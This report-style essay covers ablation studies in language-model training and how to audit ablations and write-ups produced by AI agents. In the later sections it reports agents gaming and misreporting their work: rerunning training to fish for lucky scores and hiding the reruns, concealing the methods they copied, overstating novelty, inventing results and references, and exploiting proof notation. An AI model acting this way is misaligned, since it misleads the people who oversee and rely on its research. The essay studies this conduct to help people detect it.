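Many of the company's ablations found no difference, so the decision depended on something else. The same happened when Marin tested z-loss, a small penalty that discourages the network's final outputs from growing very large. *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* compared models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 42 billion tokens with and without the penalty, under two learning-rate schedules. It found no discernible effect on the loss or the benchmark scores.

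| Change | Developer | Effect on performance in the ablation | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document masking | Hugging Face | Almost none | Adopted | Faster training on long texts |
| No position encoding in every fourth layer | Hugging Face | None on short texts | Adopted | Better handling of long texts |
| No weight decay on the vectors that represent tokens | Hugging Face | Almost none | Adopted | More stable training |
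| z-loss | Hugging Face | None | Rejected | Slower training |
| z-loss | Marin | None | Adopted | A fault in an earlier run |

The two teams got the same result for z-loss but made opposite decisions, for reasons the ablations didn't show. Hugging Face left the penalty out because its version slowed training, and the team had not fixed that by the time the main run started. Marin used it because of a problem with its 8-billion-parameter model, whose loss slowly rose when the team trained it further at a very low learning rate. The team traced the rise to runaway growth in the weights of the final layer, and z-loss stopped it.

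In all five cases, the ablation tested only whether the change did harm, so a reader judging whether a practical reason is sound needs separate evidence of the benefit. The quality of that evidence varies. Marin's developers had seen z-loss fix a fault. Hugging Face relied on the OLMo 2 developers' claim that removing weight decay from the token vectors makes training more stable, but its own loss curves were nearly identical with and without the change.

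### When "no difference" supports a cost reason

SmolLM3 uses grouped-query attention, which is a good test of the rule because its benefit can be calculated. As a language model writes, it stores two vectors per attention head for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Hugging Face calculates that Llama 3 8B would need 4 gigabytes to store these vectors for a text of 8,192 tokens if each of its 32 heads per layer kept its own. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of vectors. With eight sets per layer instead of 32, the model needs 1 gigabyte.

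The ablation then has to show that sharing doesn't hurt performance too much. Hugging Face tested networks with 1 billion parameters and found that they did significantly worse when 16 or all 32 heads shared a set. Networks with two, four or eight heads to a set "roughly match" those without sharing. The company concluded that grouped-query attention preserves performance and takes fewer resources to run.

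The company's rule refers to acceptable limits, but its account of this choice doesn't give a number for how rough a match is good enough. Without one, "no difference" may only mean, as with document masking, that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or safer treatment is not much worse than the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which works as follows for an ablation:

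1. Before the experiment, fix the largest tolerable loss of performance, m. This is called the margin.
2. Run each version n times and compute d, the average score of the standard version minus that of the cheaper one.
3. Compute the largest loss that is still plausible, U = d + 1.645 · σ · √(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and 1.645 is the value for a one-sided 95 percent limit.
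4. Accept the cheaper version if U is smaller than m.

Suppose that σ is known to be 0.5 points and that the cheaper version scores 0.2 points lower on average.

| Runs per version | Largest plausible loss (U) | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | Not established | Not established |
| 4 | 0.78 | Acceptable | Not established |
| 16 | 0.49 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

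An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference in any of the three rows, even though a loss of more than a point is plausible in the first. If the two versions are equally good, a team needs about four runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 1 point, and about 13 runs of each with a margin of 0.5 points.

The margin has to be set before the results are known, because some margin will fit any result. A team with one run per version could look at the 1.36 and claim that it had always been willing to lose 1.5 points. A better way to set the margin is to estimate how many points would be lost by saving the same memory another way. If shrinking the network enough to do that would lose 1.5 points, a loss of 1 point from sharing is a good trade.

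A change can also reliably reduce performance and still be acceptable. If the average loss over 16 runs were 0.4 points, the version that uses less memory would almost certainly be worse, but U would be 0.69. A team with a margin of 1 point could adopt it and honestly give memory as the reason. "We accepted a small loss to save memory" is often better supported than "it makes no difference".

Unlike ordinary tests, non-inferiority tests are easier to pass when something blurs the difference between the versions, such as a benchmark on which both do little better than guessing. Hugging Face's comparison may be biased in this way, because the team cut two layers from the version without sharing to keep the parameter counts level. In another of the company's ablations, a network cut from 16 layers to 12 for the same reason did worse than the original. Removing layers may therefore have weakened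 the version without sharing and made the match look closer. Comparing versions of equal size is fair for models that run on phones, but it doesn't show that sharing is harmless by itself.

### How reasons get attached afterwards

In 2018 the main complaint was that researchers explained their results without testing the explanations. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) wrote that papers often offer "speculation in the guise of explanations". One of their examples was the original account of batch normalisation, which a later paper repeated as a well-known fact. Another came from their own work, where Steinhardt had written that data with many dimensions give an attacker more room, without running any experiment on the number of dimensions.

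Lipton and Steinhardt thought that peer review might encourage researchers to credit a new architecture for gains that came from careful tuning, because reviewers prize technical novelty. Melis and colleagues had recently shown that this had happened in language modelling, where a well-tuned standard LSTM beat a series of supposedly better designs. Lipton and Steinhardt wanted more ablations, but warned that an ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". They also recommended labelling speculation clearly. For example, the paper that introduced dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, compares the method to sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation".

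Ablations are now common in technical reports, and they allow a subtler kind of post hoc rationale. A team may try a component because a rival used it, then run an ablation. When they write the report months later, they may cite the ablation as their reason because it is the most respectable one available. They can do this without lying, since people easily misremember their best reason as their original one.

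A report with no failures is one warning sign. Even if 70 percent of a team's ideas worked, ten tests would all succeed only about 3 percent of the time, so a team that reports ten successes alone has probably left out some failures. The reader then can't tell whether the team tested its reason for a design choice or kept running tests until a result supported that reason.

Dates can also help show why developers made a choice. In July 2025, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) based the choice of grouped-query attention on ablations of the 3-billion-parameter model. The charts in the company's longer guide, published that October, come from 1-billion-parameter runs. Their configuration files are in a collection named after the guide, so the team may have made or repeated these runs after the decision. Both sets of runs led to the same conclusion and both accounts give the same reason, so it is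 unlikely that the team changed its explanation. The October charts are still evidence about the effect of sharing keys and values, but the 3-billion runs more likely persuaded the team, though neither account dates the individual runs.

A stated reason is also suspect if it would have fitted any result. When an ablation finds no effect, developers can cite it to justify keeping a component because it did no harm or dropping it because it did no good, as the two decisions on z-loss show. If the developers can't name a result that would have led them to choose differently, the ablation probably didn't influence their choice.

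Even a candid account can leave the reason for a choice unclear when it offers several good ones. The Marin team tested sources of high-quality text in short runs that replaced 30 percent of the ordinary training text. None of the sources improved benchmark scores until the team gave half of that 30 percent to FLAN, a collection of tasks designed to help models learn from examples in a prompt. Most of the sources then helped. But the team left FLAN out of the next phase of the main run, explaining that it had done worse than the control when tested alone and that they distrusted its repetitive templates. Either reason could have been enough, and the account doesn't show which one was. The main run therefore used the other sources without FLAN, even though none of them had improved scores without it in the short runs.

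### Records that would settle the question

A reason written down before the result is known can't be a product of hindsight. Marin's guidelines require researchers to record something close to a reason before each experiment. Each experiment begins with a public GitHub issue (a dated discussion page) that describes the change, the model sizes, the amount of text and the measures. The issue must also give a hypothesis or goal, defined as a prediction made in advance. According to the guidelines, this "serves as a preregistration". The researcher then submits code with a small trial and an estimate of the full cost. If reviewers approve it, the experiment runs and the results go into the same issue. The public list of results includes disappointments, such as a method for transferring hyperparameters between model sizes that was judged "not worth it".

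The z-loss report is good evidence for the decision claim because it gives the team's motive for becoming interested in z-loss, which was the slow rise in loss during the 8-billion run. It is weak evidence that z-loss does no harm, since it contains neither a prediction nor a tolerable loss and concludes that using z-loss by default is "probably fine". The page was created on April 4 and last edited on May 18, so a reader needs the edit history to know which sentences were written before the results.

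Marin has also preregistered forecasts for its largest runs. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a forecast based on runs with at most a three-hundredth of the computation came within 0.2 percent of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters finished below its preregistered loss of 2.252. These forecasts are strong evidence that the team can predict how a recipe will perform, but they don't explain why it chose that recipe over another, because a team can accurately forecast the loss of a design it copied.

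To support a claim about why developers made a choice, a record written before the experiment should list the options, the reasons for and against each, and the result that would change the choice. For grouped-query attention, the record might have read: "We want four heads to share each set of keys and values because phones have little memory. If the largest plausible loss over four runs exceeds 1 point, we will have two heads share each set instead." After the experiment, the team would add the result, its decision and any departure from the plan.

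Such records are most informative when a result goes against the team's wishes. If the loss was too large and the team switched to two heads, the ablation clearly affected the decision. If every result favoured the option the team already preferred, even a perfect log can't show whether the team would have followed the rule after an unwelcome result.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what the model is designed to optimise for (Annex XI, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex 11*). The level of detail required depends on the model's size and risk. For high-risk AI systems, the European Commission's *Annex 4* also requires providers to document decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopted to comply with the Act.

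The Act's documentation duty has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers must show the documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose a systemic risk, so the law would probably not have required accounts like those of Hugging Face and Marin.

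The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that providers can use to meet their documentation duty. In one entry, providers describe how and why they made the key design choices in training, with a recommended length of about 200 words. That is enough space for a few main reasons, but not for a record of alternatives and failed trials.

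A table of ablations would not satisfy the clause by itself, because it contains results but no rationale. The clause doesn't require ablations either. A provider could submit the rationale "We chose 8 billion parameters because that was what our reserved chips could train" without running any experiment. A provider could also submit a reason that it composed after training, since neither the clause nor the form requires providers to say when the developers first held it. The Act allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. But to prove that a stated reason was false, the Commission would need the kind of dated internal records that Annex XI doesn't require providers to keep.

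## Checking ablations run and written up by AI systems

Human developers seldom keep full, dated records of why they made a choice, but when an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) does the work, a developer can automatically save its code, logs and written reasoning. Agents can now propose a change to a training setup, test it and write up the result without help. Some of the improvements they find are real, but their write-ups often leave out facts that change what the results mean, so a reader has to check the records.

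### Keeping whatever lowers the loss

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that sets an agent to work on the training of a small language model. The website Garry's List describes its three files. One prepares the data and stays fixed. Another holds the network, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines of code, all of which the agent may edit. In the third, a person writes instructions for the research. The agent then repeats a simple loop:

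1. Edit the training code.
2. Train for at most five minutes and measure the loss on validation text.
3. If the loss fell, keep the change and make the new version the baseline. Otherwise, undo the change.

Karpathy let an agent work in this way for two days on nanochat, a small model he had already tuned by hand. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He then applied all 20 to a larger model, which cut its training time by 11 percent. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the agent's model had 12 layers and the larger one had 24. The larger model's training time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

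This is good evidence for an effect claim and a modest transfer claim about the 20 changes as a group. The agent never searched on the larger model, so lucky runs on the small one can't explain the time saved on the larger one. But some of the 20 may have contributed nothing, and doubling the depth of a small model is a much smaller change than scaling up to a commercial training run.

Agents have also done well at this kind of search in other tests. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a public contest to train a small language model faster by improving its optimizer. The best validated result came from Anthropic's Fable 5, which closed 81.7 percent of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days of agent time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match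 or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimization tasks.

### Why the log is not an ablation of the final recipe

Garry's List reproduces the log of an autoresearch run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. Every row names a change that lowered the loss, much like a table of ablations, but some rows describe settings that are no longer in the final recipe, so nobody can remove them to measure what they contribute. For example, the agent cut the sliding window in some attention layers from half of the full context to a quarter, kept the change, and later cut the window to an eighth.

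In an earlier row, the agent gave more layers a short window. It measured the benefit of this change when the window was still half the context, and the benefit could be larger, smaller or negative when the window is an eighth of the context. Every row may have this problem, as in any sequence of changes adopted one after another.

When two changes are kept one after the other, the log also usually lacks the loss with only the second change, which is one of the four scores needed to calculate their interaction. gu-log calls Karpathy's improvements "additive", but the steps in a log like this add up to the total gain whether or not the changes interact. Only separate runs could show that the changes don't affect each other.

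The missing runs are feasible. For 15 changes, training the full recipe and each version with one change undone, with five seeds each, would take 80 runs, about as many as the search itself. Slightly fewer would be enough because some changes overwrote others.

Some changes may also help only under the five-minute limit. The agent halved the batch size, with the note "more steps". Very short runs may benefit more from extra updates than from accurate ones, but the opposite could easily be true in a run that lasts weeks.

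Others may owe their place to luck. If all 700 of Karpathy's experiments had tested useless changes, and the scores had varied only by chance, the agent would still have kept about six. The first change would have had a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on, and

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1.

Harmful changes would make this number smaller. Real gains would make it larger, because each one replaces a record set by luck, which useless changes had little chance of beating.

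The loop can also reject two changes that help only when combined, because it tests each one alone. The agent can still find such a pair by trying both changes in one edit, unless the developer has told it never to combine changes, to keep the results easy to read. The log would then have no score for the two together, so nobody could tell from it that they work as a pair.

Another run of the same agent may also produce a different list. Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that independent runs on the same task often stop improving at substantially different scores, and that considerable extra computation doesn't close the gap. His remedy is to split the agent into parallel copies from time to time. Each copy inherits the files but starts with an empty conversation, and the work continues from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 tasks, this did 44 percent better than picking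 the best of several independent runs with the same total computation. A design option may therefore be missing from one agent's log because the agent never got round to it, or because it didn't fit what the agent had already kept.

The history matters even more when an agent changes the network during training. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent writes small programs and inserts them as layers while the network is still learning. The company compared layers added this way with the same layers put in at the start, and found that the timing mattered. An ablation that retrains the final architecture from scratch, with and without one of these layers, therefore tests a different procedure from the one that produced the network.

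### Epoch AI's InnovationEval

Lowering the loss of an existing program is easier than inventing a method, so the research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours, without internet access, to develop a new post-training technique (a way of training a language model further after its main run) that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

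On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

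Both models reported better results than these. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the reported scores are inflated. If the models had averaged the reruns, they would have had a useful estimate of the noise.

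Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that the models had built on it. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader who checked every sentence against the code might therefore find no false statement and still misunderstand what had produced the score.

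Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so for them the task was closer to implementing a known idea. Neither fully solved it, however. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. The model did not mention SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented one substantive change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score.

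A leave-one-out run can expose a claim like Fable 5.1's. If removing the supposed novelty hardly lowers the score, the final score doesn't depend on it, though the novelty may be redundant with other parts and still help when used by itself.

InnovationEval covers only one research problem so far, and it compares agents' results with SDPO, a published success. Many human attempts with the same budget would presumably have fallen short of SDPO too, so the result is weak evidence about how agents compare with a typical researcher. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. The findings about the write-ups are more reliable because they don't depend on how good SDPO is.

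### How well models plan ablations

An agent that writes up its own method usually also decides which ablations to run, and it can leave out the one that matters most. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested how well language models choose ablations. In one task, a model reads a machine-learning paper up to the end of its method section and proposes ablations. The researchers compared these proposals with the 230 ablations reported in the 83 papers used. In the other task, a model reads one of 350 complete conference submissions and proposes missing ablations, which the researchers compared with the reviewers' requests. A panel of three language models decided by majority vote whether a proposal matched.

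The best system found 45 percent of the original ablations on average. On ten papers, the researchers also asked people to do the first task. People had an F1 score of 0.65, and the best model had 0.42. The F1 score combines the share of the original ablations that a planner finds with the share of its proposals that match one, and a perfect score is 1. Models did worse as agents with tools for inspecting the paper's files than with a single prompt that asked them to reason step by step.

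A model could miss the authors' ablations and still propose better ones, since authors sometimes choose ablations that make their method look good. Abramovich and Chechik checked for this with GPT-5.4, the strongest model in that test. Of its 105 proposals, 58 matched an ablation in the paper, and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable. The human comparison covered only ten papers, though, and newer models may plan better. A match also means only that the proposal targets the same component with a similar change, so the resulting experiment could still be unfair or too small.

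A newer study, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about research decisions in general. It gave automated research systems context comparable to what human researchers had for 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 456 attempts, the systems often failed to reach the key decisions in those papers. A different decision isn't necessarily a worse one, so this is weaker evidence of bad judgment than the 40 proposals that had no apparent value.

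Some developers add a check at the planning stage. *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the plan lists the baselines and ablations, and another language model checks it for unfair comparisons and infeasible designs before any experiment runs. The system revises the plan until the plan passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts. This could catch a badly designed ablation, but it can't ensure that the system later runs the ablation or reports it correctly.

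### What the code and logs revealed about 117 papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of agents' papers with their records in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. They had Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with K2.5 write 117 papers, 39 each, on 13 topics in computer science. For each paper, the agent chose an idea, planned and ran experiments, and wrote the paper with only brief guidelines.

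An automated reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR. But its scores are a poor measure of quality. They differed by only 0.25 points between accepted and rejected human papers, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52.

Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review every paper with access to its code and logs, and the average scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the code, because the reviewers had also changed. The researchers' own inspection of all 117 papers is better evidence.

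| Share of papers with the fault | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings don't match the records | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| References are false or contain false details | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments are too limited | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Work done differs from the plan or the paper | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The first row includes invented results, baselines that the agent reported but never ran, and components that appear in the paper but not in the code. "Too limited" can mean that the agent used a single random seed where chance matters, or tested one model size where the claim needs several. The last row includes ablations that the agent specified but never ran.

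An agent can report its numbers accurately and still produce weak evidence. Codex had by far the fewest false numbers, but it often presented its work as a pilot study and ran too few experiments. Kimi Code planned the most experiments (13 per paper) but spent the least time (about 4 hours, compared with 13 hours for Claude Code). When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex eight faster chips for the topics that needed GPUs, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

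All of these models are several generations old, and newer ones may well have lower error rates. The three agents' error rates also differ too much for any single rate to apply to "AI-written papers". But the unreported reruns in InnovationEval came from much newer models, so a reader can't assume that the problem is gone.

Two case studies from July 2026 gave agents more time and a harder problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents took their research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and had six days and thousands of dollars of computation for each. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original submissions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. R&D World reports that the scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, and one reviewer thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices".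 The reviewers were judging rival answers to their own questions, which may have made them strict. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the same study, contrasts these failures with agents' progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Autoresearch is such a task, since the loss provides a clear measure of success every five minutes.

Better-designed systems can reduce these faults. *AutoResearch* (2026, unrelated to Karpathy's program despite the name) presents a system that checks its own measurements and decides after each result whether to continue, revise or stop. The system's developers recorded 5 problems in its work, compared with 11 to 27 for other automated research systems. They were evaluating their own system, so an independent count would be useful, but the difference is large.

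### Whether the gains carry over to new settings

An agent can also report its results accurately and still have a method that works only where it was tested. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks designed to detect this. In each one, an agent must improve one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective, and the researchers score the resulting method in at least three settings. On each measure, the worst human method they provide gets 0 and the best normally gets 50. They combine the scores across settings with a geometric mean, so doing very well in one setting can't make up for failing in another.

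The best human methods averaged 42.6 (less than 50, because different methods win in different settings). The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 after revising its method. It beat the human methods in two of the twelve areas: optimization and theory (50.1 against 41.3) and robotics (45.6 against 41.7).

Revision generally improved the methods themselves. Each task included one setting that deliberately differed from the rest, and for most models the gap between the score in that setting and the scores in the others shrank from the first proposal to the last. Heavier search had the opposite effect. Lyu and colleagues ran an evolutionary search, which generates and selects many variants, using scores from only two of the three settings. Those scores held steady or improved, but performance in the third setting declined. The same happened when they trained a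 model on the feedback from its own experiments.

Agents were also poor at deciding what to test on a small scale. On five tasks about pretraining language models, each agent normally got three full tests with a 345-million-parameter model. In a variant, it could divide the computation for the first two among up to 20 tests, using models as small as 51 million parameters and any amount of training text. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of that computation. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and did worse. Five tasks is a small sample, but the results are a reason to ask why an agent chose the small-scale tests it relies on.

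Agents could also raise their scores by using larger networks. Lyu and colleagues normally reject submissions with too many parameters. When they removed this limit on some tasks, several submissions beat the best human method by using larger networks, which is not evidence of a better method. Experts who read the submissions found that in many of them, the agents had recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new.

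### An order for the audit

An ablation bundle is a set of ablations, with code, logs and analysis, that someone submits as the evidence for a design choice. A reader who receives one from an AI system should work on a read-only copy, as the reviewers did for Zhang and colleagues, so that the records don't change during the audit. The first five checks below require no training runs. They come first because they may show that an experiment never took place, in which case there is no reason to try repeating it.

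1. Match every number in the write-up to the log and settings that produced it. This would have exposed Kimi Code's invented results and the baselines it never ran.
2. Count all the runs, including those that the write-up omits, and group the nearly identical ones. In InnovationEval, this would have revealed the reruns that Sol left out. For a log like Karpathy's, it shows that the 20 successes came from 700 attempts.
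3. Search the transcript for the reasons behind each rerun and for the names of existing methods. Fable 5's remark about fishing and Astra's search for "SDPO" were both there to find. A clean transcript proves less, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.
4. Before reading the results, list the ablations that the claim needs, then compare the list and the agent's own plan with the runs. In about a quarter of the 117 papers, the work differed from the plan or the paper. The reader's own list matters because an ablation that the agent never thought of won't appear in its plan either.
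5. Compare what each arm received in parameters, training time, text and tuning. This would have caught the oversized networks in *MLS-Bench* and the slower training that made Sol's method look better than it was.
6. Retrain the final version and the baseline with new seeds, fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them. Fable 5's claimed improvement would probably have disappeared.
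7. Undo the change that the write-up credits most, and retrain. This would have shown how little Fable 5.1's main novelty contributed. If the budget allows, do the same for every other change that is still in the recipe, which would give an autoresearch log the ablation it lacks. Where two changes might depend on each other, also train a version without either.
8. Test the whole recipe in a setting and at a size that the agent never used for its search. Karpathy's 20 changes passed such a test at twice the depth, while the methods from the evolutionary search in *MLS-Bench* did worse in the setting they had not seen.

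## Deciding whether an ablation bundle can stand in for understanding

An ablation bundle can pass all eight checks even when nobody, including the AI system that submitted it, can explain why the proposed change works. A developer then has to accept or reject the design on the experiments alone. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the bundle contains and what the developer will later need to do with the design.

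### The strongest bundle a developer could ask for

In *The AutoResearch Moment*, published after Karpathy released autoresearch, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI agents can run experiments cheaply, the hard part is deciding which claims to believe. They propose that research by agents come with a "research-director bundle" of evidence, made up of an objective sheet, program boundaries, a discovery trace, a verification ledger, a provenance bundle and a role map. Google Research's Science One has a similar aim. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), it connects claims to evidence in chains that others can audit.

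The six documents would suit any kind of automated research, so a design choice also needs a list of experiments. The strongest plausible bundle would contain:

1. a claim fixed in advance, with the measure, the conditions and the largest tolerable loss on other abilities;
2. a record of every trial, including failures and reruns;
3. equal tuning for the baseline and the changed version;
4. a final comparison on new seeds, with the number of runs chosen beforehand;
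5. tests for interactions with the parts most likely to affect the change;
6. runs at several sizes, a forecast of the difference at a larger size, and a pair of larger runs to check it;
7. tests of rival explanations.

The last item belongs in the bundle even when nobody has a good explanation, because it can rule out mundane explanations. Xin's refinement to weight decay, for example, performed better mainly because it applied less decay.

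The next table estimates the compute needed, assuming that an ordinary run takes 300 GPU hours, as Hugging Face's smallest ablations did. Testing whether the change interacts with another part requires two extra versions without that part, one with the change and one without it.

| Part of the bundle | Runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning, 10 settings per version | 20 | 6,000 |
| Final comparison, 4 new seeds per version | 8 | 2,400 |
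| Interactions with three other parts, 4 seeds | 24 | 7,200 |
| Two tests of rival explanations, 4 seeds | 8 | 2,400 |
| Runs with a tenth and a hundredth of the computation, 4 seeds | 16 | 264 |
| Forecast check with ten times the computation | 2 | 6,000 |
| Total | 78 | 24,264 |

Hugging Face's whole budget for pretraining ablations would have paid for fewer than three such bundles.

Keeping a record of every trial takes little compute, but reading it takes a long time. Prime Intellect has published its agents' working notes and about 10,000 run logs. At five minutes per log, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to read the logs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated research runs at Arcadia Impact, calls for better tools to inspect such runs and judge their output.

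### What a proof settles and a bundle leaves open

In mathematics, an AI system can submit a result that nobody understands, along with a proof certificate, which is a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If a program checks each step and accepts the proof, the theorem holds in every case it covers, including cases nobody has looked at. An ablation bundle, by contrast, contains results from some conditions that are used as evidence about another, usually a much larger run.

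If a training change came out best of 700 attempts, the reader of an ablation bundle needs to know about the other 699, because the result may be luck. Failed attempts don't matter for a proof, which is just as good whether an agent found it on its first attempt or its 700th.

Checking a bundle also takes much more work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and "partially informative". Ablations are closer to biomedicine. Repeating just the final comparison in the table would take 2,400 GPU hours and still leave some doubt.

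In an ideal case the doubt is easy to calculate. Suppose that a developer draws n conditions at random from all those in which the change will have to work, and the change helps in every one. With 95 percent confidence, the share of conditions in which it fails is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 conditions that is 14 percent, and getting it down to 1 percent takes about 300 conditions. For real bundles, this formula gives no bound for a full-size run, however many small runs there are, because the full-size run lies outside the range the developer tested and isn't a random draw from the small ones.

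A certificate settles only the formal statement, which may differ from the one people had in mind. Import AI (2026) describes a proof contest in which some of DeepMind's AI agents gained credit through what a protesting agent called "local notation hacks". Somebody still has to read the statement, just as somebody has to check that an ablation bundle measures the right thing. But reading a statement usually takes far less work than understanding its proof, and no later experiment can overturn the theorem.

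### Trials that came before explanations

Few practical decisions meet the standard of a proof. Newcomen's steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for a century when Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it reduces inflammation until 1971.

Sometimes a trial is also a safer guide than an explanation. Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a risk of sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebos. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos. A doctor who knew only the trial's result would have treated patients better than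 one who knew only the theory that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

AI developers already rely on trials. Batch normalisation was worth adopting even though its original explanation was probably wrong, and Shazeer recommended gated activations without explaining why they work. Requiring an explanation for every change an AI system proposes would be stricter than the standard human developers follow.

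A bundle may even amount to part of an explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if someone had intervened on its causes. An ablation shows what the loss would have been without one component, and a bundle also covers other sizes and other combinations of parts. Woodward holds that an explanation is deeper when it answers a wider range of these what-if questions, so on his account a good bundle provides some understanding.

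It is a shallow kind, though, because Woodward's explanations rest on a relationship between cause and outcome that holds under a range of interventions and can be used to predict the results of untried ones. For instance, Xin's explanation of the weight-decay result correctly implied that reducing the plain version's decay would have nearly the same effect. A table of scores alone has no such implications to test.

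Research on the insides of trained networks has a similar problem. Researchers use causal experiments to find circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) argue in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* that these findings often remain isolated because researchers have no shared formal way to describe what a circuit computes.

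Some researchers want automated research to aim at understanding from the start. In *Discovering 108 tricks to accelerate grokking*, Liu (2026) studies grokking, in which a network suddenly gets good at new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Liu wants a system that analyses how training proceeds on any given task and derives improvements from the analysis, so that AI will "learn how to understand experiments" as well as run them. If an agent could do this, it could submit its theory with the bundle, and reviewers could test it on cases the agent had never tried.

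### What removing transistors taught about a microprocessor

The best-known warning about learning from ablations comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied their field's methods to the MOS 6502, an early home-computer processor that engineers already understand completely. Using a simulation accurate down to each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

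| Effect of removing the transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two of the games fail to start | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, so a careless researcher might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to circuits with simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, that are not specific to any game.

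An electrical engineering student can explain how the chip fetches and decodes an instruction and passes numbers to an arithmetic unit, and how that unit is built from adders and the adders from logic gates. None of this follows from the table. The other methods that Jonas and Kording tried, such as recording all the transistors at once, also found patterns but came no closer to that explanation.

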